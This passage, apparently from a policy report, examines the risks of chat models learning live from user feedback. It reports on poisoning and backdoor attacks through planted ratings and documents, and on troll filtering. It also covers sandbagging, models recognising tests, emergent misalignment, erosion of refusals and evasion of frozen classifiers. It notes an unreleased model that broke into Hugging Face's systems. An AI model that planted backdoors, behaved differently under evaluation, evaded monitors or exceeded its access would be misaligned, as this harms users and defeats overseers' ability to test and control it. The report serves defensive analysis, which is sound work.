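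The kind of training may also matter. Patel argues that reinforcement learning and self-distillation change only what is needed to get a better result, while training a model to copy whole transcripts would overwrite more of what it has learned. The results above only partly support this argument, since self-distillation did better than copying on three groups of tasks and worse on the fourth.

An adapter offers a simpler safeguard, because removing it restores the original model. It can also leave most answers unchanged. In Li and colleagues' system, the second adapter, which handles optional refinements, changed 13% of answers on an instruction-following test and none on MMLU-Pro. Training a single adapter on both corrections and refinements lowered the instruction-following score to 67.6%, from 69.7% with separate adapters. That was still higher than before training, so separating them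 helped but wasn't essential.

### Fixed releases average too

A company that freezes its model still faces these choices. The 21 models whose answers covered only 41% of people's preferences were already trained and released. A company that trains a new candidate model on stored ratings can use the same Bradley-Terry reward and ignore the same minority's preferences, and the new model can also forget old skills.

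The slower cycle gives the company time to decide whose preferences to count. It can recruit people whom its traffic underrepresents, give their choices more weight, and test rare skills before release. Zhang and colleagues did some of this when they built groups of annotators balanced by age, sex and ethnicity in five countries. But the company can still choose badly. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of people choose a model for the whole US population. The choices of 100 white participants gave higher average satisfaction than those of a representative sample of 100, but left non-white participants worse off.

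Deliberately collected samples can also come from very few people. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used preference dataset, contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people. Live traffic would represent far more people, but it would exclude anyone who had stopped using the model because it served them badly.

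## How hostile users could corrupt a model that learns from them

Well-meaning users can mislead a chat model because they are polite or can't see its mistakes, but others would mislead it on purpose. If a company trains on its users' reactions, a fraudster or a hostile government may be able to change the answers that everyone else gets. Researchers call this data poisoning, which means planting training data to change how a model behaves.

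### What happened to Tay

The best-known warning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft said at launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person (Fortune, 2016). Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after its chatbot Tay launched (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

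Neither of those statements says that users had retrained Tay. The student newspaper reports that anyone could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. A frozen model with the same feature would have posted the same words. But eWeek reports that Tay went from parroting users to producing offensive posts of its own. If so, earlier conversations may have influenced later ones, though Tay could have drawn on stored text without any change to its weights. The episode is good evidence that hostile users will find a public chatbot within hours, but weak evidence that they can corrupt one through training.

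### BlenderBot 3

Meta was more cautious when it released BlenderBot 3, a chat model with 175 billion weights, in August 2022. Adults in the United States could use it on a public website, rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) described the model in the subtitle of *BlenderBot 3* as an agent that "continually learns", but explained in a footnote that training would take place in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". They cited Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, and said that learning responsibly from the public required methods that could withstand such users. They did not say whether this was why they chose batches.

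Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the website's first three and a half months and classed about 26% as adversarial. These were conversations in which safety software had flagged more than 5% of the messages, a threshold the researchers admit is fairly arbitrary.

Many people who insulted the chatbot still rated its replies sincerely. Paid workers judged that 80.9% of the replies users liked in these adversarial conversations were good, compared with 76.6% of the replies users hadn't rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A company that discarded every rude user's ratings would therefore lose useful information, and it would still miss polite attackers.

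The effect of training on user traffic also depends on which messages the model learns from. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of BlenderBot to imitate users' messages, the share of its replies that a reward model judged good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training it on the chatbot's own replies, which a reward model had sorted into good and bad, raised the share to 90.4%. Human judges rated 94.4% of replies from the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Traffic from a site with many trolls therefore improved a model, but only after researchers had spent months sorting it and had paid people to label some of it.

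Labels from paid workers improved accuracy much more than filtering the user ratings did. A reward model trained on 94,428 raw thumbs ratings correctly classified 80.7% of test replies as good or bad. Removing ratings from users who looked unreliable raised this only to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 labels from paid workers reached 88.8%, and combining these labels with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. Paid workers also labelled the test replies, which probably favoured the reward models trained on their labels.

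### Separating helpers from trolls

The filter came from Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They reasoned that a single wrong rating may be an accident, but that someone who gives many of them is probably a troll. Their method works in four steps:

1. Software divides the ratings into several groups and trains a model on all but one of them.
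2. The model predicts the ratings in the group it has not seen, and the software repeats this for every group.
3. If a user's ratings disagree with the predictions too often, the software removes everything from that user.
4. For the remaining users, it removes only the individual ratings that disagree.

A small experiment tested how trolls affect a model that learns from users' labels of messages as safe or unsafe. Half the users were simulated trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Another version used "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. With no trolls, the trained model made errors 4% of the time.

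| What the software removed | Errors with ordinary trolls | Errors with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Every wrong label, using the true answers | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls, but with gaslight trolls, all three filters made the model worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the software had no evidence against the trolls' labels. Each experiment used only about 200 messages, from roughly 20 users, and the researchers did not test repeated rounds of learning. Still, the gaslight trolls concentrated on cases that honest users had not covered, much as a competent attacker would.

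### How 200 ratings can outweigh 50

An attacker who concentrates on one obscure subject can supply most of the feedback on it with few ratings. Suppose a chat model's users supply 10 million ratings, and an attacker adds 200 about the finances of a small charity. If honest users have supplied only 50 ratings on that subject, the attacker controls 80% of the ratings on it, even though those 200 are only about 0.002% of all ratings.

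Suppose each rating is a choice between an accurate answer and a false one, and that 45 of the 50 honest users choose the accurate answer. Without the attack, the accurate answer wins 90% of the choices. The attacker's 200 ratings reduce that to 45 out of 250, or 18%, though 41 would have been enough to give the false answer a majority. On a popular subject with 100,000 honest ratings split the same way, the attacker would need more than 80,000.

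A real model doesn't keep a separate tally for each subject, so honest ratings on related subjects may offset the planted ratings a little. What the model learned about the charity in pre-training may also counteract them. But most of the other 10 million ratings concern recipes, homework and code, so they don't train the model to prefer the accurate answer about the charity.

### What live learning adds

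Hostile users can also corrupt a model trained in batches on user data. OpenAI used the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in an ordinary update to GPT-4o, so an attacker could have contributed ratings. A company that trains in batches can avoid this risk by using only ratings from people it hires, but a model that learns live has to learn from whoever is using it.

Live learning also lets the attacker see what works. Someone who plants ratings for a batch-trained model may wait months for the next release, and then cannot easily tell whether the company used the ratings or whether they had any effect. If the model changes every five hours, the attacker can ask it about the charity after each update and keep using whatever changed the answer.

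More frequent updates give an attacker more attempts, which help even if the attacker learns nothing from failure. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. A company that releases a model every 60 days allows about six attempts a year, which gives the attacker a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. A five-hour cycle allows 33 attempts in a week, which gives an 82% chance. These figures assume that the company doesn't notice the failed attempts. With 60 days between releases, an inspection that took a few days would often catch the attacker in time, but with live learning, the model would have trained on the ratings before the inspection finished.

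### Experiments on poisoned feedback

Researchers have tested attacks on feedback in two settings that differ in how much access the attacker has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied attacks by annotators, the people a company asks to write requests and choose the better of two answers. The imagined attacker wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a secret trigger. The model would comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

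The researchers corrupted the reward model by altering only 0.5% of the training examples, or 212 of them. For requests that contained the trigger, the corrupted model scored the safer of two answers higher 44% of the time, compared with about 75% for an uncorrupted model. Its accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall, even when the researchers altered 10% of the examples.

The chat model that then learned from those rewards was much harder to corrupt. Corrupting models with up to 13 billion weights took about 5% of the examples, or roughly 2,100, although fewer were enough when the backdoor covered only one harmful topic or training went on longer. Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference to the two stages of training. The annotator influences the reward model, but cannot choose what the chat model writes during reinforcement learning or score it directly.

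Some forms of live learning would remove that obstacle by letting an attacker score the current model's own output, which Rando and Tramèr's annotator could not do. Cursor's Tab, for example, gets its reward directly from what users do with its suggestions.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like any user, can only write requests and rate the answers. To plant a false statement, the attacker has to get the model to produce it and then rate it favourably, because they cannot write it into the training data themselves. The researchers simulated such ratings, mixed them with ordinary ones and trained a model with 7 billion weights on the result.

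The planted ratings changed the model's answers to ordinary requests later on. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were planted, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In another test, the attacker promoted false but plausible financial news. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false version 73% of the time, compared with 34% with none. The ordinary ratings concerned other topics, and adding more of them did little to protect the model. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

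But the model was less likely to produce a false statement itself than to choose it from two options. When the researchers asked open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were planted. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer only 16% of the time. Few attackers could supply half of a company's ratings, so for most facts this form of the attack would fail on open questions, where it matters.

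The exception was code. Hillel and colleagues planted ratings that favoured code that skipped a security check. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were planted, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its open-ended solutions. They suggest it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it has learned. If they are right, planted ratings could also promote other habits a model already has, such as recommending one product over another.

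The main results came from a single training method. A second common method had a much smaller effect, about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although the researchers call the two comparable. They used small open models and could not test whatever protections commercial systems have.

Newer training methods are still vulnerable. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method learns from written replies, so an attacker could give the model a detailed false correction, which conveys more than a thumbs-down.

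### Poisoned documents

A better-known result concerns documents rather than feedback. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model during pre-training, even though larger models train on more text.

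The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

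In supervised fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. A similar experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

These findings do not show that 250 false ratings would corrupt a chat model. An attacker who writes a document chooses every word the model learns to predict from it, whereas someone who rates an answer only influences how likely the model is to repeat it. The experiments also did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model something more useful to an attacker might take more examples.

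Freezing a model doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the poisoned documents enter the training data before the model is frozen. But the attack also gives a reason to distrust the argument that, in live learning, enormous traffic will drown out a few attackers. Hillel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about ratings, though only on multiple-choice questions.

Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. A steady supply of honest user reactions might do the same in a model that learned live, but an attacker could plant more ratings whenever the backdoor began to fade.

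### Possible defences

The simplest defence is to learn only from trusted contributors. Experience with BlenderBot suggests that this also produces better labels, but the company would give up much of what makes live traffic attractive, including its volume and its closeness to what people really ask. Paid contributors can also be dishonest, as in the experiment by Rando and Tramèr, who point out that a company could have one annotator write a request and another judge the answers, so that nobody controls both. Live feedback lacks this protection because the same user writes the request and reacts to the answer.

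A company could instead limit how much any one account can contribute. If each account could supply only one rating per subject, the attacker in the charity example would need 41 accounts instead of one. That would stop a bored individual but not somebody who buys accounts in bulk. Ignoring new accounts, or requiring a payment or a phone number, would make the attack more expensive but would also exclude some honest people. Limits on each account would also reduce the influence of experts who rate many answers in their own field.

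The company could also set a limit by subject, for example by not learning from feedback about a subject until 1,000 established accounts had rated answers about it. This would work well against the attack on the charity. But it would also rule out learning from feedback about most obscure subjects, where a frozen model is most likely to be wrong and a correction would be most useful.

Filtering out unusual ratings works best when attackers are a minority of those who have rated a subject, but in the example they are a large majority. Software that learned from the 250 ratings what a normal reaction looked like would predict the false answer, and might discard the 45 honest ratings because they differed from that prediction. The company can reduce this danger by keeping the software that judges feedback frozen and separate from the model, as Kongsilp did in his simulations, so that an attacker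 cannot retrain both. The frozen software would still need some information about the charity.

An investigator could spot other signs of an attack without knowing the subject. Two hundred ratings of a charity that normally gets two a week would stand out, especially if the accounts were all created on the same day. Noticing this takes time, which is the main reason to delay using feedback. A delay also prevents the attacker from adjusting quickly. But if Cursor held back Composer's data for a week, it would come from a checkpoint about 33 updates old and would no longer be on-policy. A company that delays feedback long enough for a proper investigation is close to doing ordinary batch training.

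Tests on questions the company keeps out of training can catch an update that does broad damage, but they are poor at catching poisoning. A careful attacker changes only the targeted behavior, and no company could write questions about every possible target, such as every small charity. Rando and Tramèr's corrupted reward models did as well as clean ones on normal requests, and the model in *LLM Hypnosis* kept its score on general knowledge.

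Testing the subjects an update covers might work better. Before deployment, software could give the old and new checkpoints a sample of the requests behind the latest feedback and send the answers that changed most to a human reviewer. The sample might even include an attacker's secret trigger, since the attacker has to put it in the training data. But a successful correction also produces a large change, so the reviewer would have to find out whether, for example, a charity really was in financial trouble, possibly several times a day for thousands of subjects.

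If an attack succeeds, the company can restore an earlier checkpoint if it knows when the attack began. But this would also discard everything the model had learned from honest users since then. The company would still have to remove the planted ratings from its records and block the accounts that submitted them, or the next round of training could teach the model the false answer again.

Used together, these defences would probably stop most vandals, and they would make it hard to change answers on popular subjects. They protect obscure subjects much less well, unless the company stops the model from learning about those subjects from users. Nearly all of the defences also work better with more time, which is a reason to update slowly even when they don't require a fixed release.

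### Why other systems accept the risk

Recommender systems, which suggest videos or products, have learned from users' clicks for many years. Xu and colleagues note that web search has long improved from its users' behaviour too. Sellers try to manipulate such systems with fake clicks and reviews, and the operators tolerate some of it.

Recommenders can learn continuously from users with less risk because they only choose among things that already exist. A fraudulent seller may push a bad kettle up a shop's list, but the shop can remove the kettle, and the attack doesn't teach the software to produce new content. Customers can also see the alternatives and read the reviews. A chat model composes its own answer, usually presents only one, and may apply what it learned from an attacker to subjects far from the one the attacker targeted. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 resembled a recommender because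 it only chose between models.

Cursor's case is harder to explain, because its updates do change the weights of models that write code. It may be less exposed than a chat company, since an attacker would have to accept or keep enough bad code in the editor to matter among billions of tokens of other people's work. Programmers also read much of the code they accept, and run it. But these checks may not catch insecure code like that used in the experiment. Code that skips a security check runs just as well as code that includes it, so an honest programmer may keep it, and her acceptance would then reinforce the behavior the attacker introduced. Cursor may have judged that improvements it can measure every day are worth a risk that nobody has yet shown to be serious in practice.

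None of these studies documents an attacker who changed the weights of a deployed chat model through its feedback system. Researchers carried out the feedback attacks in laboratories, Tay's users probably relied heavily on repetition, and BlenderBot's trolls did not stop its successor from improving. Hillel and colleagues contacted the major model companies about their attack but did not try it on a commercial product.

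The lack of a known attack is only modest evidence of safety. The largest chat models do not learn continuously from users, so attackers have had little reason to develop techniques for corrupting them this way. A successful attack might also go unnoticed, because a planted false answer, such as one about a small charity, looks like any other mistake a chat model makes.

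## Whether safety evaluation can keep pace with new checkpoints

A company can limit the harm from flattery, forgotten skills and planted falsehoods by catching them in tests before a new checkpoint reaches users. But the results apply only to the weights tested, and a model updated continuously from user traffic would soon have different weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that continuous updating would undermine most current methods of checking model safety. A government institute that tests a model for dangerous capabilities assumes that the public will get the model it tested. The Initiative compares testing a model that learns during use to giving a driving test to a car that later rebuilds its own engine. It relies on hypothetical cases and presents no data, so it explains how test results might become outdated but not how quickly.

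### How a test result expires

CodeBot, the Initiative's imaginary coding assistant, passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. Then it learns from its users for six months.

Some of those users are security researchers who discuss software flaws for work. CodeBot learns from them how attackers exploit such flaws, though nobody intended it to, and so becomes more useful to criminals.

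CodeBot's refusals may weaken too. When it refuses a request, some users object that they need the answer for legitimate security work, and most of them are telling the truth. Suppose 1,000 people object, of whom 990 have a good reason and 10 are planning a crime. If CodeBot gives in, all 1,000 react well. Their reactions don't reflect the harm that the 10 go on to do, so training makes CodeBot more likely to give in to anyone who objects. This can happen without anyone trying to corrupt the model, because the reactions of the 990 would have the same effect on their own.

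The last possibility the Initiative raises is that CodeBot learns to recognise tests, perhaps from their formal wording, and behaves more cautiously in them than with ordinary users. It also warns that continuous testing could teach a model to pass tests instead of being safe. A company could prevent some of this by keeping its own test conversations out of the training data, but it couldn't easily exclude those of outside researchers who test the model through ordinary accounts.

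OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, lists "sandbagging" among the dangers the company is studying. A sandbagging model performs differently in evaluations than in real use. OpenAI has since recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits that would block a model from going further, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

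### What small updates can do to refusals

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its skills, so training can erode them just as it can erode a rarely used skill. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and removed much of its resistance to harmful requests. They also found that fine-tuning models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers weakened their refusals, though less severely. This second result is more relevant to live learning because it shows that training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to.

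In 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley found that training a model on a narrow task could affect its behavior well beyond that task. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the trained model then sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

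The effect depended on what the examples implied. The same kind of insecure code did not produce the wider misbehaviour when the requests explained that it was for a computer security class. Another model, trained to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared, showed the wider misbehaviour only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found little wrong.

These results make it hard to choose which tests to repeat after an update. Programming tests would be a reasonable choice after an update based on programming conversations, but they would not have revealed the change in how GPT-4o talked about people.

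Both experiments differ from live learning in ways that probably exaggerate the danger of a single update. The models learned to copy written answers, whereas Cursor's models learn from rewards for their own responses. The most damaging datasets contained one kind of bad example, while live traffic would mix those with millions of harmless conversations. A company could also add examples of proper refusals to each batch. But a live loop would keep training, sometimes on insecure code that programmers had accepted without noticing the flaw, whereas the experiments stopped after one training run. The experiments also used models that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would go wrong.

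### How long a full evaluation takes

OpenAI's framework tests for dangerous capabilities in two stages. The first uses automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has a preset score that would suggest the model had reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, receives the results and may ask for the second stage, a "deep dive". This can include attacks by human experts, tests by outside organisations and laboratory studies of whether the model helps people do biological work.

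Even the automated part takes preparation. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, testers can't tell whether it could, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, which it may have to build specially. OpenAI also uses the most powerful settings and the best available tools, because a determined attacker would. With continuous updates, engineers might have to build such a version of each checkpoint before they could measure its capabilities. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a better way to bring out the model's abilities.

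OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, shows how long a difficult judgement can take. OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. A five-hour loop would have produced 120 checkpoints in those 25 days. A routine evaluation may be much quicker, since this case was unusually hard and the 25 days are elapsed time. But even a two-week evaluation would span about 67 checkpoints.

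If the company deployed those checkpoints without a full evaluation, small risks could add up. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a serious fault that the quick tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault among n checkpoints is:

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

For the 144 checkpoints in a 30-day month, P is about 13%. For the 1,752 in a year, it is about 83%.

A fair comparison must account for how much each update changes the model. A company that releases a model every 60 days may put as much change into one release as a live loop spreads over 288 updates. If the risk of faults depends on the total amount of change, each release has a 25% chance of a serious fault before further testing, and a year's six releases have an 82% chance of at least one, about the same as live learning. The advantage of fixed releases is that they leave time for further testing. If a full evaluation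 caught nine out of ten of the faults that quick tests miss, the yearly figure would fall from 82% to about 16%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. If a new fault had only one chance a day to appear, instead of one every five hours, the yearly figure for live learning would be 31%. But a fault that neighbouring checkpoints share stays in service longer.

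### Which updates trigger a new assessment

Company policies and laws generally don't require a full assessment of every new checkpoint. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets out when the company will publish an analysis of its models' most severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier models, SB 53.

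| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Does a small update count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months have passed, or Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | Only if it makes the model significantly more capable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, or an update with an unexpectedly significant gain in capability | Normally not |
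| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, plus a check every six months | Only if its effect is material |
| California's SB 53 | Deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one | Only if the modification is substantial |

Anthropic's policy also covers models it uses only internally. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, by automating research or by acting against its developers' intentions.

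Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every model in public service on a chosen date. In the three to six months between reports, a live-learning model would go through about 430 to 860 checkpoints. Small gains in capability would eventually trigger a published analysis between reports, because Anthropic compares a new model with all those it has analysed, not just the latest. But a checkpoint that was no more capable and had weaker refusals would not trigger one, so its risks could go without a published analysis until the next regular report.

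OpenAI's framework would probably require an assessment when the company first turned on live learning, since one of its examples of a significant change is allowing customers to fine-tune a model. Later updates would normally not require one. Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High level, the first of its two danger levels, ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. The framework doesn't specify whether engineers should compare a checkpoint with its immediate predecessor or with the last one they fully evaluated. The choice matters because gains too small to notice in one update can add up over a month.

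Live learning also conflicts with how the framework uses its two levels. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must have them during development. A live-learning model is developed and deployed at the same time, so it could reach High while millions of people were using it. OpenAI may change these rules, because it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

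OpenAI says that, under the EU Code, it could have to update a model's report if, for example, further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities. It may also run what it calls lighter-touch evaluations when it releases an updated model. At its six-month check, it doesn't consider a new report necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. Read literally, the last exception could always apply to a company that expected to release a more capable checkpoint every five hours.

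SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. It leaves large developers to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. None of these rules prohibits live learning, so they don't by themselves explain why companies avoid it.

They also cover severe risks, such as weapons and major cyberattacks, but mostly not flattery or poor advice. After withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. If the model were updated every five hours, staff would have to give that approval four or five times a day.

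### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule that covers training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

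*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The people responsible for a run explain why their methods of training, containment and monitoring make it safe. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

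Live learning is a reinforcement-learning run with no planned end. Senior leaders could not properly review a new safety case every five hours, so they would have to approve the training process instead, on the argument that every checkpoint it produced within certain limits would be acceptably safe. That is harder to argue because much of the training data would be user reactions that don't exist yet, whereas engineers in an ordinary run can inspect the tasks and scoring software beforehand, as OpenAI recommends.

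OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not deployment, The Indian Express reports, and updating a model continuously from user traffic would involve both. This matters because OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before release to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave during the research stage, so it relies more on isolating the model from the outside world.

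OpenAI now believes that the responsible approach is to train frontier models "with no live internet access". It restructured its research systems after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A chat model that learned from its users while searching the web for them would not meet that standard. This is an inference, because OpenAI was writing about training in its own research systems and has not given this as a reason against live learning. Even if each checkpoint reached the public only after passing tests, those tests would have to justify in a few hours the freedom that other models are given over several stages. OpenAI also acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

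### Quick tests now, full tests later

The most practical way to keep pace is to run automated tests on every checkpoint and a full evaluation at intervals. Cursor already runs regression tests before it deploys each new version of Composer. In 2025, OpenAI endorsed a similar principle for ordinary releases. It noted that reasoning models could improve with less training than earlier models, and argued that more frequent releases called for automated tests that could keep up, with periodic deeper studies to confirm that those tests still worked.

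For this to work in a live loop, the company has to compare each checkpoint with the last version it fully evaluated. Suppose that version complies with 1% of harmful requests, and each update raises this by 0.01 percentage points. On a test of 2,000 harmful requests, consecutive checkpoints would differ by an average of 0.2 answers, which is too few to detect. After a month, or 144 updates, the model would comply with 2.44% of the requests, or about 49, up from 20. The company would almost certainly notice this increase if it compared the model with the fully evaluated version, but would probably miss it if it compared each checkpoint only with the one before.

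Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. If a company produced a checkpoint every five hours and ran 20 tests on each, and each test had a 1% chance of wrongly failing a good checkpoint, it would get about 350 false alarms a year, nearly one a day. The company could reduce these by tolerating larger drops in score, but it would then miss more real faults.

It is also dangerous for the loop to respond to a failed test by trying again. Suppose users' reactions keep teaching the model the same bad habit, and the test has a 90% chance of catching it each time. The chance of catching it 22 times in a row is only about 10%, so the habit would probably reach users within five days. A failed test therefore has to stop the loop until somebody finds the cause, which would remove some of the speed that made live learning attractive.

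The full evaluations would still lag behind. If engineers chose one checkpoint every two weeks and took two weeks to evaluate it, a fault that appeared just after they chose would not show up in the results for 28 days, because the next evaluation would start 14 days later and take another 14. By then, the loop would have deployed about 134 more checkpoints. The company could avoid this by keeping each checkpoint from users until its full evaluation was complete, but that would mean returning to fixed releases.

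### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests letting a model learn only within a set distance of the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it moves further. This would stop small changes from adding up unnoticed. The proposal requires a measure of distance that reflects danger, which the Initiative acknowledges nobody has fully developed.

An obvious choice is KL divergence, the measure that training software already uses to keep a model close to an earlier version. But an average over ordinary conversations can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 asks for help with a biological weapon, and the model goes from refusing 99% of these requests to refusing 1%. For those conversations, the divergence is:

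0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5

Averaged over all conversations, the KL divergence from the lost refusals is only 0.000045. If the model also began to open 60% of its replies with a greeting instead of 50%, that would add about 0.02, nearly 450 times as much. A limit on divergence loose enough to permit the greetings would therefore miss the lost refusals, and tightening it enough to catch them would forbid almost any learning.

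The company could measure drift on dangerous requests separately and set a much stricter limit there. That would be a good safeguard against dangers it had already thought of. It would also amount to running a safety test on every checkpoint, and deciding what to include would be just as hard.

### Keeping the safeguards frozen

The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe. This is difficult inside the model because even if a company froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, the adapter could still override a refusal.

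A safeguard outside the model is easier to freeze. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and these could stay fixed while the model learns from live traffic. If the model's own refusals weakened, a classifier could still stop the conversation. This may be the best of the proposed protections against a few extreme dangers, since the company can test the classifier thoroughly once and then leave it unchanged.

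Live learning could still weaken the protection from frozen classifiers. Users are likely to be annoyed when a classifier blocks a reply and pleased when a slightly different wording gets through. A model that learned from those reactions could discover wording that the classifier misses, even if nobody was trying to defeat it. The company could reduce this risk by excluding every conversation near a blocked subject from training. Frozen classifiers offer much less protection against flattery or bad medical advice, because no simple rule separates those from good replies.

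### Monitoring from inside the model

A company can also monitor a model's internal activity. The Initiative hopes that researchers will identify the internal mechanisms that produce refusals and check after every update that they are still intact. If 50 internal features were responsible, software could check those 50 instead of trying to cover every kind of harmful request. These checks might also reveal that a mechanism was weakening while the model still passed its ordinary tests. But current methods describe a model with fixed weights, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track these mechanisms through training.

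OpenAI already uses a simpler kind of internal monitoring. According to Help Net Security, its classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

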